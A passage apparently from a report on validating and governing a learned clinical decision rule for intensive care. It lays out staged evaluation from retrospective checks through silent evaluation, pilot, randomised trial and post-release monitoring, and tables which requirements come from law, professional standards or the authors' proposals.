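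| Retrospective checks | Does the rule identify patients who benefit from an early start? | Original timestamps, overlap, tests for hidden confounding, reanalysis of VASSPR | An early start helps no more when the rule recommends it than when it does not | Independent statisticians and intensive-care doctors |
| Silent evaluation | Does the rule give sensible advice on live data? | About 300 patients, with independent review of the advice | Reviewers find a dangerous recommendation and the team cannot correct its cause | Hospital governance committee |
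| Supervised pilot | Can staff use the advice safely? | 50 to 100 patients, with a senior doctor approving each start; reasons for overrides | Reviewers link a serious injury to the advice, or staff often misread it | Regulator and ethics committee give permission; an independent safety monitor can halt it |
| Randomised trial | Does the rule do better than usual care and a fixed threshold? | About 2,650 patients in each of three groups; deaths, disability and quality of life after six months | Results cross a preset limit for harm, or a benefit becomes very unlikely | Trial steering committee, advised by an independent data monitoring committee |
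| Monitoring after release | Do the benefits last in ordinary care? | Pooled outcomes, input checks, overrides, incident reports | Harm rises, or inputs or advice change without explanation | Hospital committee can switch it off; regulator can withdraw it |

The law requires only some of these steps. In the next table, "proposal" means that no general law or published standard requires the step, but the evidence on learned policies supports it.

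| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Authorisation or certification before sale as a device | Law |
| Ethics review, and the regulator's permission where the study's risk requires it | Law |
| Manufacturer's risk management and reporting of serious incidents | Law |
| Hospital's human oversight and event logs for high-risk AI | EU law from August 2028 |
| Written clinical safety case | Mandatory NHS standards in England; professional practice elsewhere |
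| TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI | Professional standards |
| Local validation and silent evaluation | Professional good practice |
| Menu of override reasons and a shutdown plan that the hospital controls | Proposal |
| Patient panel for the reward and retraining under other weights | Proposal |
| Comparison with a fixed threshold, and the numerical limits in the stages | Proposal |

A rule may have to repeat a stage after it reaches ordinary care. If a hospital replaces its record system, silent evaluation should start again, because the inputs may have changed. If new evidence shows that patients weigh the outcomes differently, the rule should return to the first stage, even if the software works as intended.
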